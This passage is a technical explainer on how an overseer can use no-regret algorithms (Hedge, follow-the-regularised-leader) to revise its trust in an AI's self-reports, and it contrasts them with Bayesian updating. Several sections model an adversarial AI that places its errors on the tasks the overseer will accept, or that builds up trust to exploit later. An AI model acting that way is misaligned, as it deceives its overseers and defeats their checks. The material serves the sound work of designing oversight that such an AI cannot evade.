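# Regret-minimising overseers: how a no-regret learner revises trust in an AI's reports on its own work

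## The overseer's problem and what regret in hindsight means

Regret minimisation is a method for making repeated decisions when nobody knows in advance how the outcomes will arise. It comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm decides, sees the result, adjusts and decides again. A regret-minimising overseer uses the method to decide, on each task, whether to rely on an AI system's report on its own work or do the work by hand. The measure of success is how the overseer's total losses compare, in hindsight, with the losses from making the same choice on every task.

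The overseer, whether a person or a program, can rarely check everything. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* that expert review is slow and expensive, and that AI systems make more decisions than experts can look at. So the overseer needs a rule for how far to rely on the AI and for revising that reliance as results come in.

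### The repeated decision

Every round runs through the same steps.

1. The AI does a task and reports on it. In the simplest case the report is always "this is right".
2. The overseer accepts the work or does the task by hand.
3. The outcome appears: the AI's work was right or wrong.
4. The overseer bears the cost of its decision and revises its trust before the next task.

Step 3 implicitly assumes full feedback, meaning that the overseer learns the outcome even on tasks it did by hand. This is plausible if the AI's answer is still available to compare with the overseer's own. Under partial feedback, the overseer learns the outcome after only some decisions, which changes the results a good deal.

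Gibbs and colleagues study nearly the same protocol. Their AI proposes a decision with a confidence score between 0 and 1, given by either the AI itself or a separate verifier. The overseer either lets the decision through or sends it to an auditor, who corrects any error. The errors can depend on everything that happened before, including past audits. Unlike the overseer in the setting below, theirs sees an error only when it audits. It must also keep the share of errors that escape auditing below a chosen level while auditing as little as possible, whereas the setting below counts errors and effort as losses on a single scale.

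We will use the same numbers on that scale throughout. Accepting the AI's work gives a loss of 0 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong. Doing the task by hand always gives a loss of 0.3, which covers the overseer's time and its own mistakes. If the AI is right a fraction $q$ of the time, accepting gives an average loss of $1-q$ per task, which is below 0.3 exactly when $q$ is above 0.7. Accepting is therefore better on average than doing the task by hand if the AI is right 75% of the time, but worse if it is right 65% of the time.

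### Trust and estimated reliability

In this report, *trust* means the probability that the overseer accepts the AI's work. It describes behaviour, whereas psychologists mostly use the word for an attitude. Our "trust" is therefore what Raees and Papangelis (2026) call "reliance" in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, where they reserve that term for what people observably do. They point out that someone may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it.

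The overseer may also have an *estimated reliability*, which is its belief about how often the AI is right. This is easy to confuse with trust because both are numbers between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 75%, an overseer that wants the lowest expected loss should accept every time, so its trust should be 1. If the estimate falls to 65%, its trust should fall to 0. Accepting 75% of the time because the AI is right 75% of the time gives an expected loss of about 0.26 per task, compared with 0.25 for accepting every time.

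Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this separation into their definitions. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with the person's own first judgment, and they treat the person's beliefs about who is right as a separate source of error. They also measure mistakes by the loss they cause, and the running example shows why. If the AI is right exactly 70% of the time, every level of trust gives an average loss of 0.3 per task, so an overseer at trust 0.1 does as well as one at trust 0.9.

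### Loss, lead and regret

Let $y_t$ be 1 if the AI's work on task $t$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_t$ be the overseer's trust going into that task. The overseer's expected *loss* on the task is

$$\ell_t = p_t(1-y_t) + 0.3\,(1-p_t).$$

The first term is the risk of accepting wrong work and the second is the effort of working by hand.

The *lead* after $T$ tasks is the total loss of always working by hand minus the total loss of always accepting:

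$$L_T = 0.3\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-y_t).$$

Each right result adds 0.3 to the lead, because accepting it would have avoided the loss from doing the task by hand. Each wrong result subtracts 0.7, which is the loss from an error minus the loss from doing the task by hand. A positive lead means that accepting everything would have led to a smaller total loss so far. The lead depends only on the AI's record, so two overseers with very different levels of trust in the AI can face the same lead.

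*Regret* does depend on the overseer. It is the overseer's total loss minus the total loss of the better of the two fixed choices:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \;-\; \min\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-y_t),\; 0.3\,T\Big\}.$$

For example, suppose the AI does ten tasks and is wrong on tasks 3 and 8. The overseer follows a rule with no theory behind it. Trust starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 after each right result and falls by 0.2 after each wrong one.

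| Task | AI's work | Trust | Expected loss | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.79 | −0.1 |
| 4 | right | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 6 | right | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 7 | right | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.4 |
| 9 | right | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 10 | right | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

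The losses add up to 2.56. Always accepting would have led to a loss of 2, one for each error, and always working by hand would have led to a loss of 3. Accepting is the better fixed choice, so the regret is 2.56 − 2 = 0.56, or 0.056 per task.

Compared with always accepting, the overseer's loss was 0.84 higher on the eight tasks the AI got right, because it sometimes did them by hand, and 0.28 lower on the two the AI got wrong, because it sometimes didn't accept. The difference is the regret of 0.56. All of this regret comes from caution on the tasks the AI got right, even though the two errors stand out more in the record.

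Adding fixed mixtures to the benchmark, such as accepting 80% of the time, would not change it. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from the two pure choices (here 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2), so it can never be lower than the loss from the better one. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) make the same point for any number of options.

### What makes a learner no-regret

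One good record proves little, since any rule looks clever on the right sequence of outcomes. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret goes to zero on every sequence. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) states the condition for the worst case, which in the notation above reads

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\,\max_{y_1,\dots,y_T} R_T = 0.$$

Total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. If it grows like the square root of $T$, for example, a regret of 10 after 100 tasks becomes 100 after 10,000 tasks, and the average regret per task falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

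We demand this for every sequence because the AI may not have a fixed error rate, which ordinary statistics would assume and measure the overseer against. The developer may swap in a new version overnight, the tasks may get harder, and the AI may adapt to what the overseer lets through. In his 2026 foreword to Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning*, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi presents regret as the answer to this difficulty, because even without a distribution behind the data, and so without an expected error to estimate, one can still compare the learner's losses with those of a reference strategy on the data that actually arrived.

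No overseer that follows a deterministic rule can be a no-regret learner, which is the main reason for treating trust as a probability. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the general proof, and it carries over easily. An adversary can work out each of the overseer's decisions in advance, so it can make the AI wrong on every task the overseer is about to accept and right on every task the overseer is about to do by hand. If the overseer accepts $a$ tasks out of $T$, its total loss is $a + 0.3(T-a)$. The loss would have been $a$ if it had always accepted and $0.3T$ if it had always worked by hand. The overseer's regret is therefore the larger of $0.3(T-a)$ and $0.7a$. It can minimise this by accepting 30% of the tasks, which makes the two equal, but its regret is still 0.21 per task, however long the game goes on.

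Randomising defeats this adversary, provided the AI can't foresee the coin flip. The AI can know the overseer's trust and the whole history without knowing whether this particular piece of work will be accepted. Several algorithms then achieve no regret, including Hedge, which shifts trust according to the lead.

### Why the comparison class matters

"No regret" means doing about as well as the best fixed choice, which may itself be poor.

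Suppose the AI handles 100 tasks, half of them data entry, which it always gets right, and half of them contract summaries, which it always gets wrong. Accepting everything costs 50 and doing everything by hand costs 30. An overseer that pays 30 has zero regret. It has also gained nothing from having an AI at all, while an overseer that accepted only the data entry would have paid 15. Guo and colleagues draw the same line in their framework. Their "rational baseline" is the better of always following the AI and always following the human, and their "rational benchmark" is the best anyone could do by using the information in each case. They treat the baseline as the minimum a human-AI team should beat. A no-regret guarantee gets the overseer to that minimum, in the long run, and promises nothing above it. (Their baseline is an expected payoff under a known distribution, whereas regret uses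 the record as it happened, but the comparison is the same in spirit.)

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines a stricter measure, *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner with the best choice on each separate task. For the ten-task record, the best choices are to accept the eight right results and do the other two tasks by hand, for a total loss of 0.6. The homemade rule's dynamic regret is then 1.96, compared with 0.56 against the best fixed choice. No overseer can guarantee low dynamic regret on every sequence. If a fair coin toss determines whether the AI is right, the best choices lose 0.15 per task on average, and an overseer without foresight loses at least 0.3. A guarantee that holds on every sequence therefore needs a weaker benchmark. Some benchmarks fall between these two, such as the best fixed choice for each type of task, or the one used in "swap regret", which matters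 against a strategic AI.

The benchmark has a second weakness, which may be more serious for AI oversight. Regret takes the AI's record as given. A loss of 2 for always accepting is calculated from the errors that actually occurred, but an AI that adapts to its overseer might have made quite different errors had the overseer always accepted. Hartline describes the standard model as stateless, meaning that a choice affects only the current round's payoff. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) notes that regret has a much clearer meaning when the adversary fixes its choices before the game begins. Against an adaptive AI, the no-regret guarantee still holds mathematically, but it no longer describes what would have happened under the other policy.

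No regret is still a useful property. Hartline calls it a lower bound on rationality, since anyone who always best-responds also satisfies it. An overseer with high average regret over a long record would have done better on that same record by making one fixed choice throughout.

### Other things called regret

In everyday speech, regret is an emotion, the wish that one had chosen differently. Hindsight regret is a sum, so a program can have it without feeling anything. A person can also feel regret when their hindsight regret is zero. Someone who accepted all ten pieces of work in the table might well wish they had done tasks 3 and 8 by hand, yet their hindsight regret is zero. If by luck they had worked by hand on just those two tasks, it would have been −1.4.

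Economists use "regret" for a feeling that people foresee and try to avoid. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) proposes that people give up some money to avoid the sense of loss they would feel on learning that another option would have been better, and that this explains some choices that expected-utility theory can't. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed a similar theory in the same year. Both theories describe how a person weighs options before choosing. A no-regret learner needs no such feeling, and its regret is a score calculated only after it has chosen.

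The closest related idea is the minimax-regret rule in statistics. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defines the loss of an act as the gap between the best result available in the true state of the world and the result the act gives. Others called this quantity regret, but Savage disliked the word as "charged with emotion". The rule is to choose the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. His simplest illustration is an even-money bet on an event of unknown probability, where following the rule means flipping a fair coin to decide whether to bet.

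Savage's rule can also be applied to a single task in the running example. Accepting wrong work gives a loss 0.7 higher than the best choice would have, and redoing by hand what the AI got right gives a loss 0.3 higher. With trust $p$, the two possible regrets are $0.7p$ and $0.3(1-p)$. The larger one is smallest at $p = 0.3$, where both equal 0.21, so the rule recommends accepting with probability 0.3. That is defensible for one decision made in complete ignorance. But an overseer that repeated it on every task would still be at trust 0.3 after a thousand right results in a row, with a regret of 210. To be a no-regret learner, it has to revise its trust based on the AI's record.

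## How Hedge and follow-the-regularised-leader revise trust

The simplest way to use the AI's record, called *follow-the-leader*, is to do whatever would have worked best so far. The overseer accepts the AI's work if the lead is positive and does the task by hand otherwise. This section assumes full feedback, so the overseer can update the lead after every task, including those it did by hand.

Follow-the-leader works well if the AI has a steady error rate. Its regret grows only when the better choice so far changes, and then by at most 0.7. If the AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the better choice's lead grows by 0.2 per task on average and soon becomes permanently positive. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) prove that, for any number of options, the leader almost surely changes only finitely often when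 losses are independent draws and one option is better on average.

The rule fails badly against an AI that errs exactly when the overseer accepts. The lead starts at zero, so the overseer does the first task by hand, and the AI turns out to be right. This raises the lead to 0.3, so the overseer accepts the second piece of work, which is wrong, and the lead drops to −0.4. Two right results raise it to 0.2. The overseer accepts again, and the work is wrong. After ten tasks the lead is back at zero and the pattern repeats.

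In each block of ten tasks, the AI gets seven right and three wrong. The overseer accepts the three wrong answers and does the other seven tasks by hand, so its loss is 3 + 7 × 0.3 = 5.1. Always accepting the AI's work, or always doing the tasks by hand, would have lost 3. The overseer's regret is therefore 2.1 per block, or 210 after 1,000 tasks.

An AI of this kind can force a regret of at least 0.21 per task on any deterministic rule. Follow-the-leader's regret is exactly 0.21 per task, so no other deterministic rule would have done better. Extra caution doesn't help. If the overseer waits for a lead above 5 before accepting anything, the AI can be right 17 times in a row, and then the same pattern sets in around a lead of 5 instead of 0.

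### Hedge

Under follow-the-leader, a small change in the lead, from −0.1 to 0.2, moves trust from 0 to 1. Hedge instead makes trust rise smoothly with the lead.

1. Give each option, accepting and working by hand, a weight of 1.
2. Accept with a probability equal to the weight on accepting divided by the sum of the weights.
3. When the outcome appears, multiply each option's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where the loss is what that option gave, or would have given, on this task. The number $\eta$ is the learning rate.
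4. Go back to step 2 for the next task.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on working by hand shrinks by about 14% on every task, because working by hand always loses 0.3. The weight on accepting stays the same after a right result and shrinks by 39% after a wrong one. After ten right results, the weights are 1 for accepting and 0.22 for working by hand, so trust is 1/1.22 = 0.82. If the eleventh result is wrong, the weights become 0.61 and 0.19, and trust falls to 0.76.

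The overseer doesn't need to store the weights, because only their ratio matters and the ratio depends only on the lead. Dividing both weights by the weight on accepting gives

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta L_t}}.$$

After ten right results the lead is 3, so trust is again 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82. The wrong result lowers the lead to 2.3 and trust to 0.76.

With this learning rate, each right result multiplies the odds of accepting (trust divided by one minus trust) by 1.16, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.70. Seven right results exactly offset three wrong ones. This ratio comes from the losses (0.3 against 0.7) and is the same at every learning rate.

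Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published a forerunner of Hedge, the weighted majority algorithm, in 1994. It takes yes-or-no predictions from several advisers, sides with the group that has more total weight, and then cuts by a fixed factor the weight of every adviser who was wrong. It is deterministic, so it can't be a no-regret learner. Ortner's *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* (2022) quotes a guarantee that limits its mistakes to somewhat more than twice the best adviser's. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge, from 1997, extended the idea to arbitrary losses and turned the weights into probabilities. Its update resembles Bayes' rule and matches it for one particular loss and learning rate.

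### The regret bound

Suppose there are $K$ options, each with a loss between 0 and 1 on every task. Whatever the sequence of losses, Hedge with a fixed learning rate satisfies

$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof follows the total weight over time. If the overseer loses a lot, the total weight must shrink a lot, but it can never fall below the weight of the best option. So the overseer can't lose much more than the best option does.

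To make this exact, let $S_t(a)$ be the total loss of option $a$ after $t$ tasks, and let $W_t = \sum_a e^{-\eta S_t(a)}$ be the total weight. At the start $W_0 = K$. At the end, the sum is at least as large as its largest term, so

$$W_T \ge e^{-\eta S^*},$$

where $S^*$ is the total loss of the best option.

Now consider a single task. Let $p_t(a)$ be the probability of choosing option $a$, $\ell_t(a)$ the loss of that option, and $\ell_t$ the overseer's expected loss. Then

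$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)} \;\le\; e^{-\eta \ell_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. As a function of $\eta$, the logarithm of the middle expression starts at 0 with slope $-\ell_t$. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most $-\eta\ell_t + \eta^2/8$.

Multiplying these ratios over all $T$ tasks gives

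$$e^{-\eta S^*} \;\le\; W_T \;\le\; K\,e^{-\eta \sum_t \ell_t + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives the bound. De Rooij and colleagues split the regret into the same two parts. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a cruder inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma and gets $\eta T/2$ as the second term, which doubles the final regret bound.

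The first term falls as the learning rate rises, and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$. For two options and 1,000 tasks, the best learning rate is about 0.075 and regret is at most 18.6, or less than 0.02 per task. For 10,000 tasks the bound is 59, or 0.006 per task. The bound grows slowly with the number of options. With 100 options, say 99 AI systems and working by hand, it is 48 for 1,000 tasks.

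With exactly two options whose losses can be anything from 0 to 1, the best regret bound any algorithm can guarantee is about $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$, or roughly 13 for 1,000 tasks. Thomas Cover found this bound in 1967, and *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* gives a fast algorithm that achieves it. Hedge isn't quite optimal here, but its bound also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

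Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable, even in the running example. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, at random. Every overseer then loses 300 on average over 1,000 tasks, whatever its trust. But chance moves the lead away from zero, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, and the hindsight benchmark is whichever fixed choice did better. That choice loses only about 294.2 on average. Every overseer therefore has an average regret of about 5.8, simply because it couldn't predict which choice chance would favour.

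### Follow-the-regularised-leader

Hedge belongs to a larger family, which also starts from follow-the-leader but adds a penalty for extreme choices. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) sets trust to the value $p$ that minimises

$$\underbrace{0.3\,t - p\,L_t}_{\text{past loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\eta}R(p)}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The first part is what the overseer would have lost by keeping its trust at $p$ on all $t$ tasks so far. It would have lost $0.3t$ by always working by hand, and each unit of trust would have reduced that loss by the lead. The function $R$ is lowest at $p = 1/2$ and rises towards both ends. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) treats the penalty as the loss on an imaginary task zero, after which the overseer follows the leader. As the record grows, the real tasks outweigh the imaginary one.

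Without the penalty, the minimum is at $p = 1$ if the lead is positive and at $p = 0$ if it is negative, which is follow-the-leader again. A very high learning rate has the same effect, because it divides the penalty down to almost nothing.

Hedge comes from the *entropy* penalty, $R(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the minimum lies where

$$L_t = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

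Solving for $p$ gives $1/(1+e^{-\eta L_t})$, the formula above. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) states the same equivalence for any number of options.

The *quadratic* penalty, $R(p) = (p-\tfrac12)^2$, has slope $2p-1$. Setting $L_t = (2p-1)/\eta$ gives

$$p_{t+1} = \frac12 + \frac{\eta L_t}{2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Trust now follows a straight line until it hits one of the ends.

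This rule also has low regret, for a reason that applies to the whole family. Imagine an overseer that can see one task ahead, and on each task uses the trust that FTRL would choose after the outcome. A result that Orabona traces to the statistician James Hannan in 1957, the be-the-leader lemma, shows that someone who follows the leader with this foresight never loses more in total than the best fixed choice. Counting the penalty as task zero adds at most its range, so the regret with foresight is at most $1/(4\eta)$. The real overseer is always one task behind. But a single outcome changes its trust by at most $\eta/2$, so being behind adds at most $\eta/2$ to its loss each time. Regret is therefore at most

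$$\frac{1}{4\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2},$$

which for 1,000 tasks and the best learning rate is 22.4. A finer count of the second term brings the figure down to 15.8, slightly below Hedge's 18.6. With many options Hedge is the safer choice, because its guarantee grows with the logarithm of their number inside the square root, whereas the usual guarantee for the quadratic penalty grows with the square root of the number itself.

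### A first failure and a long record

The two penalties lead to different behaviour. The table shows how one wrong result changes trust after records of different lengths. Hedge has a learning rate of 0.5 and the quadratic rule has 0.25, so they respond equally when the lead is near zero.

| Record before the failure | Lead | Trust under Hedge | Trust under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
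| none | 0 → −0.7 | 0.50 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.41 |
| 10 right | 3 → 2.3 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 0.88 → 0.79 |
| 20 right | 6 → 5.3 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 1 → 1 |
| 100 right | 30 → 29.3 | 0.9999997 → 0.9999996 | 1 → 1 |

If the first result is wrong, both rules lower trust by 0.09. If a wrong result follows ten right ones, the quadratic rule still lowers trust by 0.09, because its steps are equal, while Hedge lowers it by 0.06. Under Hedge, a wrong result lowers trust less the longer the record of right results before it.

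The quadratic rule reaches complete trust at a lead of 4, after 14 right results. Further right results increase the lead but not trust, and the surplus acts as a buffer against errors. After twenty right results, the first two errors leave trust at exactly 1 and the third lowers it only to 0.99. The overseer records every error in the lead, even though an onlooker might conclude that it had stopped paying attention.

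Hedge never sets trust to exactly 0 or 1, so the overseer always has some chance of making either choice. This makes little practical difference with full feedback. It matters much more when the overseer sees outcomes only for work it accepts, because at a trust of exactly 0 it would accept no work and see no further outcomes.

After 100 correct results, it takes 43 failures in a row under either rule before trust drops below one half. That is reasonable if the failures are bad luck, but slow if the AI has changed.

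### Choosing the learning rate

The two terms of Hedge's regret bound correspond to two sources of loss. An overseer with a low learning rate is slow to accept good work, while one with a high learning rate overreacts to results that mean little. Hartline similarly describes the choice as one between adapting quickly and staying stable against adversarial noise.

The next table gives the regret after 1,000 tasks for two AIs, one that is always right and one that repeats the ten-task pattern on which follow-the-leader failed.

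| Learning rate | AI always right | Pattern that defeats follow-the-leader | Guarantee for any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.5 | 0.3 | 70.6 |
| 0.075 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 63.9 |
| follow-the-leader | 0.3 | 210 | none that grows slower than $T$ |

A learning rate of 0.5 is much better than 0.075 if the AI is flawless, and 0.01 is better if its record hovers around the break-even point. The overseer picks 0.075 because it doesn't know which of these cases it faces. The worked example uses 0.5, which suits a run of about 20 tasks but would be the wrong choice for a run of 1,000.

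This calculation needs the number of tasks in advance, which an overseer usually doesn't know. With the *doubling trick*, the overseer guesses a number and sets the learning rate for it, then doubles the guess and starts again whenever the tasks exceed it. The guarantee gets worse only by a constant factor, but every restart throws away the AI's record, and discarding that evidence is hard to defend.

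A better method is to lower the learning rate gradually. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, show that setting it to $2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ on task $t$ keeps regret below $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every $T$. With two options, the learning rate is $1.67/\sqrt{t}$, or about 0.5 on task 11 and 0.05 on task 1,000. The regret guarantee after 1,000 tasks is 26.3, compared with 18.6 for an overseer who knew the number of tasks beforehand. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the best possible guarantee for two options when the number of tasks is unknown, which is 20.7 after 1,000 tasks. The overseer has to calculate trust from the whole lead each time, because multiplying the weights step by step assumes a constant learning rate.

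Lowering the rate gradually has another advantage, which can't be seen from the worst-case guarantees. Suppose the overseer expects a million tasks and fixes the learning rate at the recommended 0.0024. If the AI turns out to be flawless, the overseer's regret is still about 294, nearly all of it from doing tasks by hand early on. With the decreasing rate it would be about 2. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove more generally that if losses are independent draws and one option is better on average, regret stops growing under the decreasing version but is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ under the fixed-rate and doubling versions.

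The overseer can also let the record set the learning rate. De Rooij and colleagues propose AdaHedge, which begins as follow-the-leader and lowers its learning rate only as the extra loss from abrupt shifts in trust builds up. The proof above bounds this extra loss by $\eta/8$ per task, but the overseer can calculate its actual value as it goes. Their second algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between AdaHedge and follow-the-leader, and its regret stays within a constant factor of the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and AdaHedge's guarantee. For an overseer that expects a mostly honest AI with a fairly steady error rate but can't rule out something worse, this seems a more sensible target than the worst case alone.

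### Why the overseer has to randomise

The overseer loses all of these guarantees if it applies a fixed threshold to trust, such as "accept whenever trust is above 0.5". Under both Hedge and the quadratic rule, trust is above 0.5 exactly when the lead is positive, so the overseer would make the same choices as follow-the-leader and have the same regret of 210.

Randomising avoids this because the AI can't foresee the coin flip, even if it knows the overseer's trust. But the regret bound doesn't prevent the AI from building up trust and using it later.

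The overseer can carry out the draw with a method that goes back to Hannan. Before each task it adds a random number to the lead and accepts if the sum is positive. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave the modern analysis of this method, *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, in 2005. The distribution of the random number plays the same role as the penalty in FTRL. A number drawn uniformly between $-1/\eta$ and $1/\eta$ reproduces the quadratic rule exactly. A draw from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, reproduces Hedge. This is the two-option case of an equivalence that Hartline notes. The overseer needs a fresh number for each task. If it kept the same number throughout, an AI could roughly infer the number from the overseer's decisions and would then face a deterministic rule again.

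The bounds concern expected loss, and the actual loss will differ because the overseer randomises. If the AI makes 300 errors in 1,000 tasks, the coin flips add a standard deviation of at most 7.2 to the overseer's total loss, which is smaller than the guarantee of 18.6 but not negligible.

Some organisations will dislike deciding at random whether to check a piece of work. They can instead split their decisions in proportion to their trust. Ortner describes a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz to replace one randomising predictor with a group whose members split in the right proportions. If a hundred people receive the same report and 82 of them rely on it, their average loss equals the expected loss at trust 0.82. A single overseer with a hundred separate pieces of work could accept 82 and redo 18, but it would have to pick the 18 at random, since an AI that could predict them would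 put its errors in the other 82.

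## How this differs from updating by Bayes' rule

The more familiar way to learn from a record is to form a belief about how often the AI is right and update it by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian overseer starts with several hypotheses about the AI's reliability and assigns each a probability. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. After each outcome, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of that outcome if the hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It estimates the AI's reliability by averaging the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and accepts the AI's work whenever this estimate is above 70%.

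Like Bayes' rule, Hedge multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the outcome. The two methods differ in what the factor measures and in how the overseer uses the weights to make a decision.

### Bayes' rule as a special case of Hedge

Suppose the overseer considers two hypotheses, that the AI is right 50% of the time and that it is right 99% of the time. The overseer can run Hedge with these hypotheses as the options if it has a way to score them. Under *logarithmic loss*, or log loss, a hypothesis that assigned probability $m$ to what happened has a loss of $-\ln m$. When the AI is right, the loss is 0.69 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.01 for the 99% hypothesis. When the AI is wrong, the losses are 0.69 and 4.61.

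With a learning rate of 1, Hedge multiplies each weight by

$$e^{-(-\ln m)} = m,$$

which is the likelihood. So Hedge with log loss and a learning rate of 1 is exactly Bayes' rule, and equal starting weights are a uniform prior. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, gives the derivation for any finite set of forecasters, whose forecasts may depend on the whole record so far.

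Bayes' rule is itself a no-regret method for log loss. The Bayesian overseer's forecasts assign the whole record at least $1/K$ times the probability that the best of its $K$ hypotheses assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that the overseer's total log loss is at most $\ln K$ above that of the best hypothesis. For two hypotheses this bound is 0.69, however long the record, whereas Hedge's guarantee for losses between 0 and 1 grows like $\sqrt{T}$. But the overseer's actual losses come from accepting wrong work and doing tasks by hand, and its regret in those losses can be large even when its regret in log loss is small.

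### The invented likelihood

With any other loss, Hedge keeps the form of Bayes' rule but replaces the likelihood with $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) points out that this factor need not be a well-defined likelihood, since it isn't derived from probabilities for the observations.

In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.5, Hedge multiplies the odds of accepting by 1.16 after a right result and by 0.70 after a wrong one. A Bayesian overseer would revise its odds by the same factors if it thought that the AI was right either 75.1% or 64.6% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.075, the two figures would be 70.8% and 69.2%. A low learning rate therefore amounts to suspecting that the AI's accuracy is very close to the break-even point, where each result is weak evidence. An overseer using Hedge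 need not believe any of these figures, because they follow from the losses and the learning rate alone.

Even with the same weights, the two overseers would act differently. After ten right results, the weight on accepting is 0.82. A Bayesian with that much belief in the 75.1% hypothesis estimates the AI's reliability at 73%, so it accepts every time, whereas Hedge accepts with probability 0.82.

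With three options, the translation can fail. Suppose the overseer can also make a quick check, with a loss of 0.1 on right work and 0.5 on wrong work. At a learning rate of 0.5, the hypothesis matching this option would have to give probability 0.71 to a right result and 0.32 to a wrong one, which add up to 1.03 instead of 1. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) states more generally that weights based on losses are an ordinary Bayesian belief only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data.

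### When the model is wrong

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, with its errors occurring at random. Accepting everything would lose 0.2 per task on average, so the overseer should accept. The Bayesian overseer considers only two hypotheses, that the AI is right 50% of the time or 99% of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability.

Each right result raises the log-odds of the 99% hypothesis (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the 50% hypothesis) by $\ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.683$. Each wrong result lowers them by $\ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.912$. The average change per task is

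$$0.8 \times 0.683 - 0.2 \times 3.912 = -0.236.$$

After 100 tasks the log-odds average −23.6, or about 18 billion to one in favour of the 50% hypothesis. Their standard deviation at that point is 18, so good luck can keep them higher for a while. On average, the overseer accepts only about 30 pieces of work in all, then works by hand forever, at 0.3 per task.

Both hypotheses are wrong, and Bayes' rule settles on the 50% hypothesis because its log loss is lower, at 0.693 per task against 0.929. The 99% hypothesis is closer to the truth in percentage points, but it incurs a large log loss on each error because it gives errors a probability of only 1%. An overseer that believed the 99% hypothesis would still make the better decision. The Bayesian overseer's regret in log loss is at most 0.69 in total, but its regret in the losses it actually bears ends up at 0.1 per task.

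Hedge scores the two decisions directly. The lead of trusting the report over the other decision grows by 0.1 per task on average, so trust approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.2 per task. Over 1,000 tasks with a learning rate of 0.075, Hedge loses about 210 on average, while the Bayesian overseer loses about 297.

A Bayesian would fairly reply that the two hypotheses are at fault. If the overseer instead starts with a uniform prior over reliabilities from 0 to 1, its estimate after $r$ right results in $t$ tasks is $(r+1)/(t+2)$. The estimate approaches 80%, so the overseer accepts.

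But the richer model's condition, $(r+1)/(t+2) > 0.7$, rearranges to a lead above 0.4. This overseer is therefore following the leader with a slightly higher threshold, and an adaptive AI can exploit it in the same way. No prior prevents this, because an overseer that always takes the decision with the lowest expected loss follows a deterministic rule.

### Changing the loss or the learning rate

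Statisticians have their own remedy for wrong models. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed *generalised Bayes* in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013). It replaces the likelihood with a loss chosen for the purpose at hand:

$$\text{new belief in } \theta \;\propto\; \text{prior}(\theta) \times e^{-\omega \times \text{total loss of } \theta}.$$

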